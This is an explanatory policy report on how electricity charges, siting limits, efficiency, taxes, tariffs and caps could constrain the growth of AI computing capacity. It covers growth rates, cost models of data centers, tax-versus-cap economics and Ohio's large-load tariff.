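# Energy, siting, efficiency and chip policy as ways to constrain AI computing growth

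## What AI computing capacity consists of and how fast it grows

Computing capacity for AI, or compute, consists of specialized chips that do the arithmetic AI models need to learn from data and answer requests. Companies install these chips by the thousand in large buildings called data centers. Compute has grown very quickly since 2023, and it depends on things that governments already regulate, such as electricity, land and trade. A government that wants to slow the growth or move it elsewhere therefore has several policy levers. It can raise electricity prices for data centers, ration connections to the grid, refuse permits for new buildings, set efficiency standards, restrict who may buy advanced chips, or cap chip production and AI training outright.

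### Training and inference

A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, needs compute for training, when it learns patterns from a vast quantity of text, and for inference, when the finished model answers requests. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts one of the largest recent training runs at about 10²⁶ calculations and one chatbot answer at about 10¹⁴, so the training run takes as much arithmetic as about a trillion answers. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, so inference would match that training run after about a thousand answers per user.

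The final training run also accounts for only a small part of the compute used to develop a model. At OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, it took less than a quarter of research and development compute, and most of the rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. Epoch AI, a research organization that supplies most public measurements of compute, estimated in work with the Electric Power Research Institute that training, experiments and inference each drew about a third of AI's power. Inference is easy to spread over many sites, but a large training run is simplest with all its chips in one place, which is why the largest sites are so large. Google DeepMind has nonetheless trained models across several campuses.

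A free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. Generating video, or having an AI agent work through a long task on its own, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer, according to the International Energy Agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Total energy demand therefore depends heavily on what people ask the models to do.

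### From chip to data center

AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all AI chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. Because chips differ in speed, the usual unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's value in this unit by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The calculation uses chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

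A server combines several AI chips with ordinary processors, memory and networking gear. Servers sit in refrigerator-sized racks, and by 2027 one rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. A data center consists of rows of these racks, plus cooling and electrical equipment.

The industry measures the size of a data center by its electrical power. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 1.2 kilowatts, so one gigawatt equals the average use of about 800,000 homes. The leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI site of 2026, at 1.4 million.

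To get such a site running, a developer needs finance, land, permits, electricity and chips, and usually pursues several of them at once. Epoch AI estimates that the total cost of ownership for a 1 GW site is $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. Permits depend on planning authorities that already have a surge of applications to handle. For electricity, the developer either applies for a grid connection or builds generators on the site, and many American developers have turned to gas turbines because grid connections are slow. Chip supply is limited by high-bandwidth memory, which the IEA expects to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027.

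A site's time to power, which runs from the decision to build until the site runs on electricity, can be short. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a 140 MW site online in 122 days with the help of gas turbines.

### How power becomes compute

Four quantities determine how much computing a site does:

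**compute = facility power × (1/PUE) × performance per watt × utilization**

Facility power is the total power a site draws. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is that total divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. At a PUE of 1.2, a 120 MW site delivers 100 MW to its computing equipment and uses 20 MW for cooling, power conversion and other overhead.

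Performance per watt is the amount of computing the equipment can do with each watt it receives. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives a figure of up to 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt for the H100 chip alone. Utilization is the share of that potential actually used, which falls below 100% when chips stand idle or wait for data. Statistics on compute capacity do not account for it.

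PUE measures only part of the overhead in an AI data center. AI chips use about 40% of the power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At a site with a PUE of 1.2, about 83 of every 100 watts reach the computing equipment, and 40 of those reach the AI chips. The other 43 go to ordinary processors, memory, networking and losses inside the servers. In the identity, those 43 watts lower performance per watt but do not affect PUE.

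Because the four quantities multiply, their growth rates add, as long as the rates are in doublings per year. Suppose facility power doubles in a year and performance per watt rises by 40%, while PUE and utilization hold steady. Compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 = 2.8. In doublings, power contributes 1 and performance per watt 0.49, for a total of 1.49. Two thirds of the growth comes from power and one third from better hardware. (Plain percentages do not add this way: 100% and 40% combine to 180%.)

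Actual sites have grown much like this. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power reaching the computing equipment has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Compute has therefore doubled 1.71 times a year and power 1.20 times. The difference of 0.51 doublings a year comes from performance per watt, which implies an improvement of 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI measures directly on leading chips. Across a broader set of chips, the improvement is slower, at 26% a year.

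If facility power stopped growing, compute could therefore still grow by up to 40% a year as operators replaced old chips with new ones. Lowering PUE would add far less. PUE cannot fall below 1, so a site at 1.2 can make a one-time gain of at most 20%.

### The size of AI capacity in late 2026

At the end of 2025 the world's AI chips needed about 30 GW to run at full power, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI estimated this by counting the chips that the five largest suppliers had sold, multiplying by each chip's rated maximum power, and multiplying again by 2.5 to account for everything else on the site. The figure is closer to an upper bound than a measurement of actual use, because chips seldom all run at full power at once and some of those sold had yet to come online.

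Two rough calculations carry the figure forward a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that world compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. With a 40% gain in performance per watt, power would have grown about 1.9 times, to some 55 GW by the end of 2026. The second calculation starts from the 99 large sites that Epoch AI covers, which have 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment. Cooling and other overhead add 20% to 50%. In September the list had 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. If the share is still about that, the world total is between 43 and 54 GW, or somewhat less if the longer list covers a larger share. A range of 40 to 55 GW seems reasonable.

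Forecast electricity consumption is consistent with an AI capacity that probably averaged a little over 40 GW during 2026. The research firm Gartner, as reported by Tom's Hardware, expects data centers of all kinds to use 565 terawatt-hours (TWh) that year, with servers built for AI taking 31%. That is 175 TWh, or an average of 20 GW. Gartner counts cooling separately, and adding a proportional share of it raises the AI total to about 30 GW, as one would expect from equipment running somewhat below its rating.

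Epoch AI's customs and production data indicate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of the world totals is roughly 22 GW at the end of 2025 and 30 to 40 GW a year later, or a little less if American chips are more efficient than average. For comparison, 451 Research put the grid demand of all US data centers, AI or not, at 61.8 GW in 2025 and 75.8 GW in 2026, as reported by Quartz (2026). Gartner's figure for dedicated AI data centers in the United States is far smaller, about 68 TWh a year or an average of 8 GW, presumably because many AI chips are in buildings that also do other work.

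Growth has slowed from its peak. New capacity per quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence is not statistically significant.

| What grows | Factor per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compute added each quarter, worldwide | 2.5 | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
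| Compute capacity, worldwide | 2.6 | one year, published November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Compute at the largest single site | 3.3 | since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Power at the largest single site | 2.3 | since mid-2024 | Epoch AI |
| Power for the largest training runs | 2.2 | historical trend | Epoch AI |
| Performance per watt of leading chips | 1.4 | historical trend | Epoch AI |
| Electricity use of AI-focused data centers | 1.5 | 2025 | IEA |
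| Electricity use of all data centers | 1.17 | 2025 | IEA |

The IEA's figure for annual growth at AI-focused data centers, 50%, is lower than the near-doubling that chip sales imply. Part of the gap may arise because the IEA measures energy used in a certain class of building, while Epoch AI measures the rated power of chips, wherever they are. Until someone reconciles the two figures, the best estimate is that AI's power use grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year.

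Forecasts differ more than measurements do. The IEA expects supply chain shortages to limit growth, so it projects that all the world's data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW. Ostrovsky extends the current trend and gets 100 GW for AI data centers in the United States alone. Forecasters also make large revisions. The research firm BloombergNEF raised its estimate of US data center demand in 2035 from 106 to 194 GW within seven months (James 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). If a restriction is judged by comparing later growth with a forecast, the result will therefore depend mostly on which forecast is used.

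### Who pays for it

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Capital expenditure by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise by another 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. Five of these companies now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production. By November the IEA was tracking 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) puts the spending behind the boom at $4 trillion.

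The companies can no longer pay for all this out of income. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the same five owners' combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They have to borrow or raise the difference, so the pace of building depends partly on interest rates and investors' willingness to fund it. So far, there is real demand for the capacity. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

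### Why people want to constrain the growth, and why others object

People want limits on AI computing for different reasons, and a measure that satisfies one group can be useless to another. Electricity customers worry about paying for the power plants and lines that data centers need. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest to the data center buildout. Neighbors object to pollution. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide spiked near an xAI site after the company installed gas turbines. In a March 2026 Gallup poll cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), 71% of American adults opposed AI data centers in their area. Climate advocates focus on data center emissions, which the IEA expects to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total.

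People worried about AI safety care about the total amount of compute. More compute generally yields more capable models, and they want time to learn how to control such models before developers build them. Moving a project from Ohio to Malaysia satisfies the neighbors in Ohio but does nothing for safety advocates, because it doesn't reduce total compute. Governments care about their position relative to rivals, so a state may restrict a rival's access to chips while speeding up construction at home.

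Opponents of constraints on AI computing first cite its economic benefits. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, and has become a leading source of growth in private investment. The IEA sees early signs that AI raises productivity in some sectors. It also estimates that proven uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if obstacles to wider adoption are removed. Data centers don't always raise electricity bills. Where the grid has spare capacity, selling more electricity spreads its fixed costs over more customers, and in states with many data centers, such as Virginia, retail prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

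Supporters of rapid growth emphasize science and medicine. If AI speeds up the search for treatments, slower growth would mean more illness and death, though nobody can yet measure that harm as they can electricity costs. Supporters also argue that a limit adopted by only one country mostly helps its competitors, and they point to China. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, but American AI companies warn that the United States could lose its lead if it runs short of energy.

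## What decides whether a restriction slows growth

A government can pass any of these restrictions and still leave the growth of AI computing where it was. Whether a restriction works depends on seven questions:

- Does it act on the input that is actually scarce?
- Can companies replace that input with something else?
- How much of the blocked capacity do they build elsewhere?
- Does it lower the rate of growth, or only cause a delay?
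- Does it hit AI or all computing?
- How soon does it act?
- Can a government reverse it?

Whether a restriction slows growth depends partly on which input is scarce. A construction ban, for example, has no effect if builders are held back by a lack of chips. Policy writers often call the places where a measure can act "leverage points", a term from systems analysis that the environmental scientist Donella Meadows popularized in her 1999 essay *Leverage Points*. The essay ranks twelve ways to change a system, with taxes, subsidies and standards last, rules fifth, and goals and worldviews near the top. The ranking is little help here because it ignores scarcity, so it would put a construction ban, which is a rule, above an electricity tax even when chips are the scarce input. Meadows herself called the order tentative.

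### The binding constraint

AI computing needs all its inputs together, so the one in shortest supply limits how fast it can grow. Adding more of the others won't speed up growth. Course material from Stanford compares this binding constraint to the weakest link in a chain.

Imagine a country that halves the number of grid connections it grants to new data centers each year. The effect depends on whether chips or power are scarce at the time:

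| | Chips scarce | Power scarce |
|---|---|---|
| New chips available, by the power they need | 10 GW | 15 GW |
| New grid connections without the rule | 24 GW | 10 GW |
| New grid connections with the rule | 12 GW | 5 GW |
| Capacity added without the rule | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| Capacity added with the rule | 10 GW | 5 GW |

The capacity the country adds each year is the smaller of its chip supply and its power connections. When chips are scarce, the rule has no immediate effect, because it cuts connections from 24 GW to 12 GW and there are only 10 GW of chips to connect. When power is scarce, there are no spare connections, so the same rule halves the year's additions. The rule may also start to limit growth later in the first case, since 12 GW of connections would be too few if chip supply doubled to 20 GW the next year.

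People in the industry disagree about whether power or chips limit growth. The Washington think tank CSIS argued in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) that the limit was power. It said that large cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already owned, and that new data centers in Northern Virginia waited up to seven years for a supply. C.C. Wei runs TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all AI chips. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said a cloud company had told him that it started work on its power supply five or six years earlier and that its bottleneck was now TSMC's silicon. Buyers have an interest in telling their supplier to build more factories, but TSMC also said it was short of capacity.

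The dispute continued through 2026. In June, eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) attributed tight chip supplies to shortages of memory and of packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. Days later, after the Digital Gateway project in Virginia was cancelled, Hsiao (2026) suggested in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure* that land, power and community support might now matter as much as chips. By October, Morgan Stanley analysts expected more chips to arrive than there would be places to put them. Bryant (2026) reports in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* their estimate that US developers will have about a third less electricity through 2028 than those chips would need.

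These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because companies can face different shortages. A cloud company that secured its power years ago can be short of chips, while a newcomer with chips on order lacks the power to run them. Morgan Stanley's figure also covers only the United States over the next two years. Chips and power are probably both close to limiting growth there. If so, cutting the supply of either would slow growth, while adding more of just one would do little.

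Supplying power involves several inputs, including generation and delivery. CSIS stresses generation. It finds almost no spare capacity nationally, so each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of reliable supply in the same region. The magazine Works in Progress considers the choice of power source a distraction and gives priority to delivering power where it is needed. The difference matters for policy because a limit on new power plants restricts generation, while a limit on grid connections restricts delivery.

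### Replacement and displacement

Companies respond to a restriction by looking for a substitute. In the power-scarce country, the most direct one is generating electricity on site. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of firm equipment orders for this purpose. They expect only about 3 GW of American computing capacity to run this way by the end of 2026, so the substitute exists but takes years to deploy.

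On-site generation also moves the bottleneck from the grid connection to air permits, gas pipelines, turbines and skilled workers. CSIS warned in 2025 that plants with turbines ordered that year were unlikely to run before 2030. Developers turned to smaller engines from other manufacturers, and the number of suppliers with large off-grid orders rose from 12 to 22 in a year. After a year of shortage, developers may find substitutes for an input that looks irreplaceable at today's prices.

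Operators can also respond by getting more computing from the same power. BloombergNEF, as Bryant reports, suggests that they could replace old chips in existing data centers with new ones. At the usual 40% annual gain in performance per watt, a new chip does 2.7 times as much computing per watt as one three years older. Replacing 2 GW of three-year-old chips therefore adds as much computing as 1.3 GW of new sites. Efficiency can also increase use by making computing cheaper, an effect called rebound. Replacing chips this way uses them up faster, so if enough operators do it, chips become the scarce input again.

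Companies can also build somewhere else. Displacement is the share of blocked capacity that reappears in another place. The move can be short. xAI's Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, and its power plant is on the Mississippi side. That made Mississippi, rather than the Tennessee county, responsible for the air permit. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months without a permit and approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant in March 2026.

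Suppose the power-scarce country loses 5 GW to its new rule. Companies then add 1 GW with on-site generators, gain the equivalent of 1.3 GW by swapping chips, and build 1 GW abroad. The country ends up 2.7 GW short and the world 1.7 GW short. If chips are scarce worldwide, displacement can approach 100%, because a chip that one country can't power goes to a buyer in another.

### Lost capacity and slower growth

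When something grows fast, even a large loss costs little time. Suppose compute grows at a continuous rate *g*, so that in *t* years it multiplies by *e*^(*gt*), and a restriction then removes a share *x* of it once. Growth continues at the old rate from the lower level. The delay is the time it takes to get back to where it was:

(1 − *x*) × *e*^(*g* × delay) = 1

**delay = ln(1/(1 − *x*)) / *g***

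If compute triples every year, *g* is ln 3, or about 1.10. Losing 10% of compute then delays growth by 0.105/1.10 = 0.096 years, or about five weeks. The delay is shorter when growth is faster. Epoch AI expects chip capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026, compared with 2.6-fold for the world.

| Growth per year | 10% lost | 50% lost | 90% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5×, for comparison | 14 weeks | 21 months | 5.7 years |
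| 2.6× (world) | 6 weeks | 9 months | 2.4 years |
| 3× | 5 weeks | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| 4× (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 4 weeks | 6 months | 1.7 years |

Here *x* is a share of all computing, not of one year's construction. When compute triples in a year, two thirds of the year-end total is new, so a restriction has to stop 15% of that year's construction to reduce the total by 10%.

The calculation also needs to allow for companies moving construction abroad. Suppose the United States blocked 30% of its additions in a year and companies built half of that capacity elsewhere. If the country's share of new capacity matches its 72% share of AI compute, the world loses 0.30 × 0.72 × 0.5, or 11%, of the year's additions. At growth of 2.6 times a year, that loss is 6.6% of the year-end total, a delay of a little under four weeks.

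Lowering the growth rate *g* is far more powerful than a one-time loss of compute. Compute takes ln *M*/*g* to grow *M*-fold, so halving *g* doubles the time to reach any later level. If compute triples every year, a tenfold increase takes 2.1 years, or 4.2 years with *g* halved. After four years at the lower rate, compute has grown 9-fold instead of 81-fold, which puts it two years behind, and the delay keeps growing. A one-time loss of 10% causes a permanent delay of only five weeks.

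AI revenue pays for computing, which brings in more revenue. Meadows argued that weakening a self-reinforcing loop like this usually does more than strengthening the forces against it. A measure that takes a share of every year's investment weakens the loop, while canceling one site barely affects it.

The delay formula holds only if growth resumes at its old rate. Companies could catch up faster if they stockpiled chips during a restriction, though Bryant doubts that they want to store hardware that goes out of date. Recovery could also be slower. If builders can complete only 10 GW a year regardless of existing capacity, losing 5 GW of construction causes a six-month delay.

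### Taxes and caps

A tax sets a price and lets companies choose how much to use, while a cap sets the quantity and lets the price adjust. The economist Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that for every cap there is a tax with the same result, if the regulator knows everyone's costs and benefits. The two differ when the regulator is unsure. If it misjudges costs, a tax leads to too much or too little of the activity, while a cap is too expensive to meet or too loose.

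Weitzman's main formula gives the advantage of a price over a quantity:

**Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²)**

For AI, the quantity is the amount of computing that companies give up. σ² is the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of giving up one more unit, and *C*″ is how steeply that cost rises. *B*″ is negative and measures how quickly the benefit of each further unit falls. If that benefit falls faster than the cost rises, Δ is negative and a cap is better. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them is wasteful, but offering a price is worse because it may bring too few planes, which would be disastrous.

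The choice between a tax and a cap therefore depends on why people want the limit. A tax suits the goal of cutting carbon dioxide, because each tonne avoided brings about the same benefit whichever data center would have emitted it. A cap is better for protecting a local grid that fails above a certain load. A cap also suits AI safety if the danger rises sharply beyond some amount of compute, though nobody knows where such a threshold would be.

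Taxes have an extra advantage when many companies have unrelated costs, because a single tax leads the companies that can cut most cheaply to cut the most. The five companies that own most AI compute buy similar equipment, so the advantage is probably small here. Trading can give a cap much of the same benefit, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a tradable cap for AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers a percentage tax on purchases of data center compute, which operators could pass on to developers and users.

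How well a tax works depends on how much demand responds to price. (This is ordinary economics, not part of Weitzman's result.) If a 10% price rise lowers demand by only about 1%, a 20% tax cuts computing by less than 2% and mostly raises revenue. The price would have to rise about ninefold to cut computing by 20%. A cap at 80% of current use would achieve the same cut directly, if the government can enforce it.

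AI companies seem to care much more about speed than price. CSIS notes that xAI rented mobile gas generators, which cost far more to run than a large power plant, to avoid waiting for the grid. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of an on-site plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt, against revenue of up to $100 billion a year from using that gigawatt to sell AI answers. The revenue figure is a best case, since much of a developer's computing goes to research that earns nothing directly, but even a tenth of it would cover the plant within a year. Smaller developers that depend on borrowed money are probably more sensitive to cost.

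In Weitzman's terms, weak demand response means that *C*″ is large, so a tax at the right level works about as well as a cap. But that level is hard to find and hard to get through a legislature. A cap, on the other hand, makes existing capacity more valuable, and unless the government auctions the permits, the current owners collect the money that a tax would have raised.

### Scope, speed and reversal

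Most data center electricity still goes to computing other than AI, so a limit on all data centers also affects banks, hospitals and video services. It may even affect them more than AI developers, who can often outbid them if companies have to compete for scarce power. A restriction on AI chips avoids most of this effect on other computing.

How soon a restriction slows growth depends on which stage of data center construction it affects. Amazon typically buys servers a few months before a data center opens, so a ban on chip sales would affect new sites within months. A freeze on new applications for grid power would have no effect at first, because projects already in the queue would keep connecting, in some places for years.

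Repealing a restriction doesn't always undo its effects. A legislature can end a tax in one vote, and costs fall as soon as the repeal takes effect. But a developer that abandoned a site may have lost its place in the interconnection queue and sold its turbines, and Holbrook and colleagues already see a resale market for turbines from failed projects. Easy reversal helps a government that wants a short pause while it writes safety rules, but it weakens a measure meant to last, because companies that expect a repeal can keep buying land and ordering equipment while they wait.

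## Raising costs through electricity charges, taxes and finance

A government can make AI computing more expensive by taxing electricity or the carbon dioxide released in generating it, charging data centers more for using the grid, ending their tax exemptions, putting tariffs on servers, or making it harder for them to borrow. A company that values the computing enough can pay the extra cost and build as planned. The effect of a charge therefore depends on how large it is relative to the other costs, which are mostly for chips.

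### What each charge adds to the cost of a gigawatt

A 1 GW site that runs at full power all year uses 8.76 TWh. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that American data centers pay 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $75 per megawatt-hour (MWh). At that price, the site's electricity costs $657 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that such a site costs $8.5 billion a year in total, so electricity makes up about 8% of the cost.

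Equipment and buildings account for most of the rest. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, puts the cost of building 1 GW at about $30 billion. If 70% of that is computing hardware, as in the Carnegie study, the hardware costs $21 billion. The study assumes that hardware lasts four years and that buildings and electrical equipment last 15. Spread over those lifetimes at a 6% cost of capital, the $30 billion comes to about $7 billion a year. Electricity brings the total to $7.6 billion, which leaves a plausible $0.9 billion for maintenance, staff and other costs.

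On these figures, five illustrative charges would add the following:

| Charge | Added cost per year for 1 GW | Share of $8.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Tax that doubles the electricity price | $660 million | 8% |
| Carbon price of $100 a tonne, on gas power | $350 million | 4% |
| Sales tax of 6% on hardware | $360 million | 4% |
| Tariff that raises all hardware prices by 12% | $730 million | 9% |
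| Cost of capital of 9% instead of 6% | $610 million | 7% |

A 12% rise in hardware prices adds more to the cost of AI computing than a doubling of electricity prices. Governments that want to make AI computing expensive should therefore tax chips and servers before electricity.

*Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) gives an emission factor for an efficient gas plant of 111 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule of electricity, or 0.40 tonnes per MWh. A carbon price of $100 a tonne would therefore add $40 per MWh to the cost of gas power. It would add $93 to coal power, which emits 0.93 tonnes per MWh, and nothing to wind, solar or nuclear power. A carbon price is thus much better at changing where a data center gets its power than how much computing it does, which suits people whose concern is the climate.

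The effect of higher costs depends on how strongly demand responds. If a 10% rise in cost lowers demand by 1%, doubling the electricity price would lead companies to buy about 0.8% less computing. At the world's growth rate of 2.6 times a year, that is a delay of three days. If companies instead have fixed budgets and buy as much computing as they can afford, they would buy 7% less, a delay of four weeks. All five charges together would add about a third to costs, and even with fixed budgets the delay would be only about 15 weeks.

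Companies can also avoid some of these charges. A tax on grid electricity gives a data center another reason to build its own power plant, unless the tax also covers self-generated power. A carbon price applies to on-site generators only if the law includes them. These generators often burn more fuel per unit of electricity. A turbine that converts a third of its fuel's energy into electricity emits about 0.54 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, a third more than the efficient plant.

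### Carnegie's model of what a data center is worth

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a new 100 MW data center and calculated how much various costs and delays would reduce its value to investors. They ran the model for ten countries, including the United States, Germany, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

The site in the model belongs to a large cloud company that pays for it from its own cash flow. The site uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, which the company replaces every four years. The company initially rents out each chip for $10 an hour, close to the lowest on-demand price in May 2026, and the chips are in use 70% of the time. That brings in nearly $200 million a month once the site is full. Rental prices then fall as newer chips come out.

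The model adds up 12 years of revenue and subtracts construction, equipment, operating costs and taxes. It discounts future money at 6% a year after inflation. It then adds the site's value at the end of the 12 years, estimated as eight times its average annual earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. The total for the American site is roughly $10 billion.

Each result is the average of two cases, one in which the owner waits for a grid connection and one in which the owner runs the site on gas generators until the connection is ready. In the study, the time from project approval to first operation in the United States is 30 months with the wait and 18 months with generators, an average of 24. Filling the site with chips takes another year.

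| Change | Loss in value of a 100 MW US site |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by 50% | $221 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate server tariff | $172 million |
| Turbine cost doubles (gas generator case only) | $168 million |
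| Electricity price rises by 25% | $110 million |
| Immediate tax deduction for equipment ends | $61 million |
| Hot climate, which makes cooling harder | $60 million |
| Modest server tariff | $43 million |
| Natural gas price doubles (gas generator case only) | $20 million |

A one-year delay costs an owner more than any of the charges. Doubling the electricity price costs about 80% as much as the delay, ending state tax incentives about 60%, and a moderate server tariff about a third. An owner would therefore rather pay double for electricity than open a year late, which is consistent with companies renting expensive generators to avoid the grid queue.

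The charges also leave most of the site's value intact. Doubling the electricity price, ending the state incentives and the immediate deduction, and adding the moderate tariff would together cost about $1 billion, leaving the site worth $9 billion. Since 5% more revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%, all four charges together reduce it by about as much as a 6% fall in revenue, such as a drop in the rental price from $10.00 to $9.40 an hour.

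The cost of delay in the model comes mostly from the discount rate. Delaying the same cash flows by a year at 6% lowers their value by 5.7% (1 − 1/1.06), close to the model's 5.4%. The study also discusses how a developer that gets computing sooner can train better models, win customers and use the revenue to build more, but its revenue figures leave this effect out. For a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, a year's delay probably costs far more than $543 million per 100 MW.

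Other omissions matter for policy:

- The model values one site. It has no estimate of how many sites companies would cancel if values fell by 10%, which is the number a government would need.
- The owner never has to borrow. Smaller companies pay higher interest and often sell their computing under long contracts at a discount, so the same charges take a larger share of their profits.
- The clock starts after land and planning permits are in place, so the model does not include delays before then.
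- The assumption that computing earns the same revenue in every country is doubtful for South Korea, where cloud prices for an earlier generation of chips were 23% higher.

The individual figures are also less precise than they look. The model discounts cash flows by whole years, so a delay that pushes a chip purchase into the next year can make the site look more valuable. That is why a six-month delay costs well over half as much as a one-year delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put more weight on the trends than on any single number. They also favor building faster in democracies, though the ranking of costs doesn't depend on that view.

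The comparison of countries shows why small differences in cost rarely decide where a data center goes. The UAE ranks first, with a value 3.5% above that of the second-ranked American site and a wait of 22 months. Germany ranks last, with a wait of 42 months. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. The baseline excludes the war between the United States and Iran. If the conflict were long, the UAE would fall to sixth, with a value 7.8% below that of the United States.

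### Ending tax exemptions and taxing servers

Many American states exempt data center equipment from sales tax to attract projects. Repealing the exemption raises the price of the equipment, which is a data center's largest expense, and owners pay the tax again each time they replace their chips. In the Carnegie model, losing typical state incentives costs $338 million, about the same as a six-month delay. A developer facing a repeal would therefore gain nothing by moving to a state with the exemption if the move delayed the project by more than six months.

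That makes a repeal more useful for raising money than for slowing construction. Most projects under way would stay and pay the tax. Projects still being planned could choose another state at little cost, and some would do so unless all states repealed at once, which would leave them no domestic alternative. The immediate deduction for equipment is a federal rule, so companies couldn't avoid its repeal by moving to another state. But it only lets them deduct the cost sooner, and ending it would reduce the site's value by just $61 million.

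Server tariffs appear to have little effect in the model, mainly because of the particular tariff tested. The moderate version is a 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with sellers passing 60% of it on to buyers. This makes the affected servers 12% more expensive, and the loss is $172 million. If all hardware became 12% more expensive, the loss would be much larger. A 100 MW site needs about $2.1 billion of hardware at the Maryland office's price, so the first set alone would cost an extra $250 million before tax relief, and the owner would pay the increase again every four years. The model's figure is presumably lower because some servers come from other countries.

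A broad hardware tariff could therefore be one of the stronger ways to raise the cost of computing, but only inside the country that imposed it. The same servers could go to Canada or the UAE without the charge. The tariff would also raise costs for domestic developers, which works against a government that wants to keep AI development at home. A tax at the chip factory would be harder to avoid, so it would better suit a government that wants less computing worldwide.

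### Large-load tariffs and the Ohio queue

Utilities must decide years ahead how many power lines and substations to build. A developer can ask several utilities for electricity for the same project, and if requests cost little, utilities receive many of them. Large-load tariffs make a request expensive to abandon by requiring the customer to sign a long contract, pay a minimum bill whether or not it uses the power, and pay a fee if it leaves early.

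AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, is the best-known test. By the summer of 2025 it had stopped accepting new data centers because 50 customers had asked for a total of 30 GW, about three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. In July the state's utility regulator ordered a special tariff for data centers, which it said would protect other customers while still letting data centers thrive (PUCO, 2025). For up to 12 years, large new data centers have to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they sign up for, according to Energy Central's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*.

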